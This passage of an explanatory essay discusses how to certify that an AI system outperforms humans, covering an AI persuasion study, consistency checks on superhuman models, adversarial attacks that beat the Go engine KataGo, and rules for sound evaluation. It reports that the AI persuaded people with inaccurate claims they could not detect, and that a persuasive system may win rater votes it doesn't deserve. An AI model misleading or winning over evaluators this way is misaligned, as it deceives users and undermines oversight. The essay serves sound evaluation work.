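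The team also measured actual donations. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. On the policy questions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

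These outcomes measure persuasion well, but not whether the advice is good. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. This is a concern for any rating based on votes, because a system that is better than experts at persuading people may also be better at winning votes it doesn't deserve.

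### Contradictions as evidence

Even when nobody can check whether an answer is right, it may be possible to show that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this idea to test systems in fields where people can't reliably judge correctness, by looking for decisions that break a simple rule. A chess engine, for instance, gave opposing evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

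The person running the check doesn't need to know how good a chess position is, only that equivalent positions should get the same evaluation. This makes the method useful for testing a system that outperforms its examiners.

Passing a consistency check proves very little, because a system can be consistent and still be wrong. An engine that rated every position as even would never contradict itself, and neither would a forecaster who predicted that no sports record would ever change.

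Failing a consistency check shows that at least one of the system's answers is wrong, and that the system can't be trusted on questions of that kind without further checks. It doesn't show that humans would do better. People contradict themselves too, and a chess engine that misjudges some positions can still beat every human it plays. To test a claim of superiority, it is more useful to compare how often the system and human experts fail the same checks, and how serious the resulting mistakes are.

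### What a sound certificate would need

A certificate should specify the version of the system and the conditions it worked under, including time, number of attempts and access to tools. The persuasion study shows how much these conditions can matter. The certificate should also specify who the humans were, how they were paid, and whether they could study the system first, as the Go expert who beat KataGo did by learning from records of successful attacks.

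To show that a system beats the best humans on average, the tester should choose the opponents and the number of games in advance, so that the match can't be stopped after a lucky run. If the system's true win rate is 60%, about 150 games without draws give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%. If the true rate is 55%, it takes about 620 games. The tester should also record the results against each leading human separately, since beating one by a wide margin doesn't guarantee beating another.

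A claim that nobody can beat a system needs a search for weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest three ways to measure the result:

- whether the system makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid
- how much computation it takes to train an attacker that beats it
- whether the system can overcome an attack by thinking for longer

A tester can't certify that no successful attack exists, but could report that attackers with, say, a quarter of the system's own training computation never won more than 5% of games. People should also be allowed to try the attacks. After each attempt to fix a weakness, testers have to search again with new attackers, because the old ones will usually fail even if the weakness remains.

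A claim that a system is a certain number of rating points above the human level should be supported by direct contests between the system and people, with a lower bound on the gap calculated from those results alone. Any larger figure should come with the chain of opponents used to estimate it and a test of whether the rating gaps along that chain can be added together. One such test is to have the newest system play some of the oldest opponents directly.

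When a task has no winner, certifying performance above the human level requires an outcome that the system can't improve just by impressing a rater. For a forecast, that could be what later happened, and for a computer program, whether it still works after a year. When only expert opinion is available, raters should compare the system's work with that of leading experts, without knowing who produced which and with enough time to check both. The tester could also plant known errors in some of the work and report how many the raters caught. If they caught only 30%, their preference for the system would be weak evidence that its work was more accurate.
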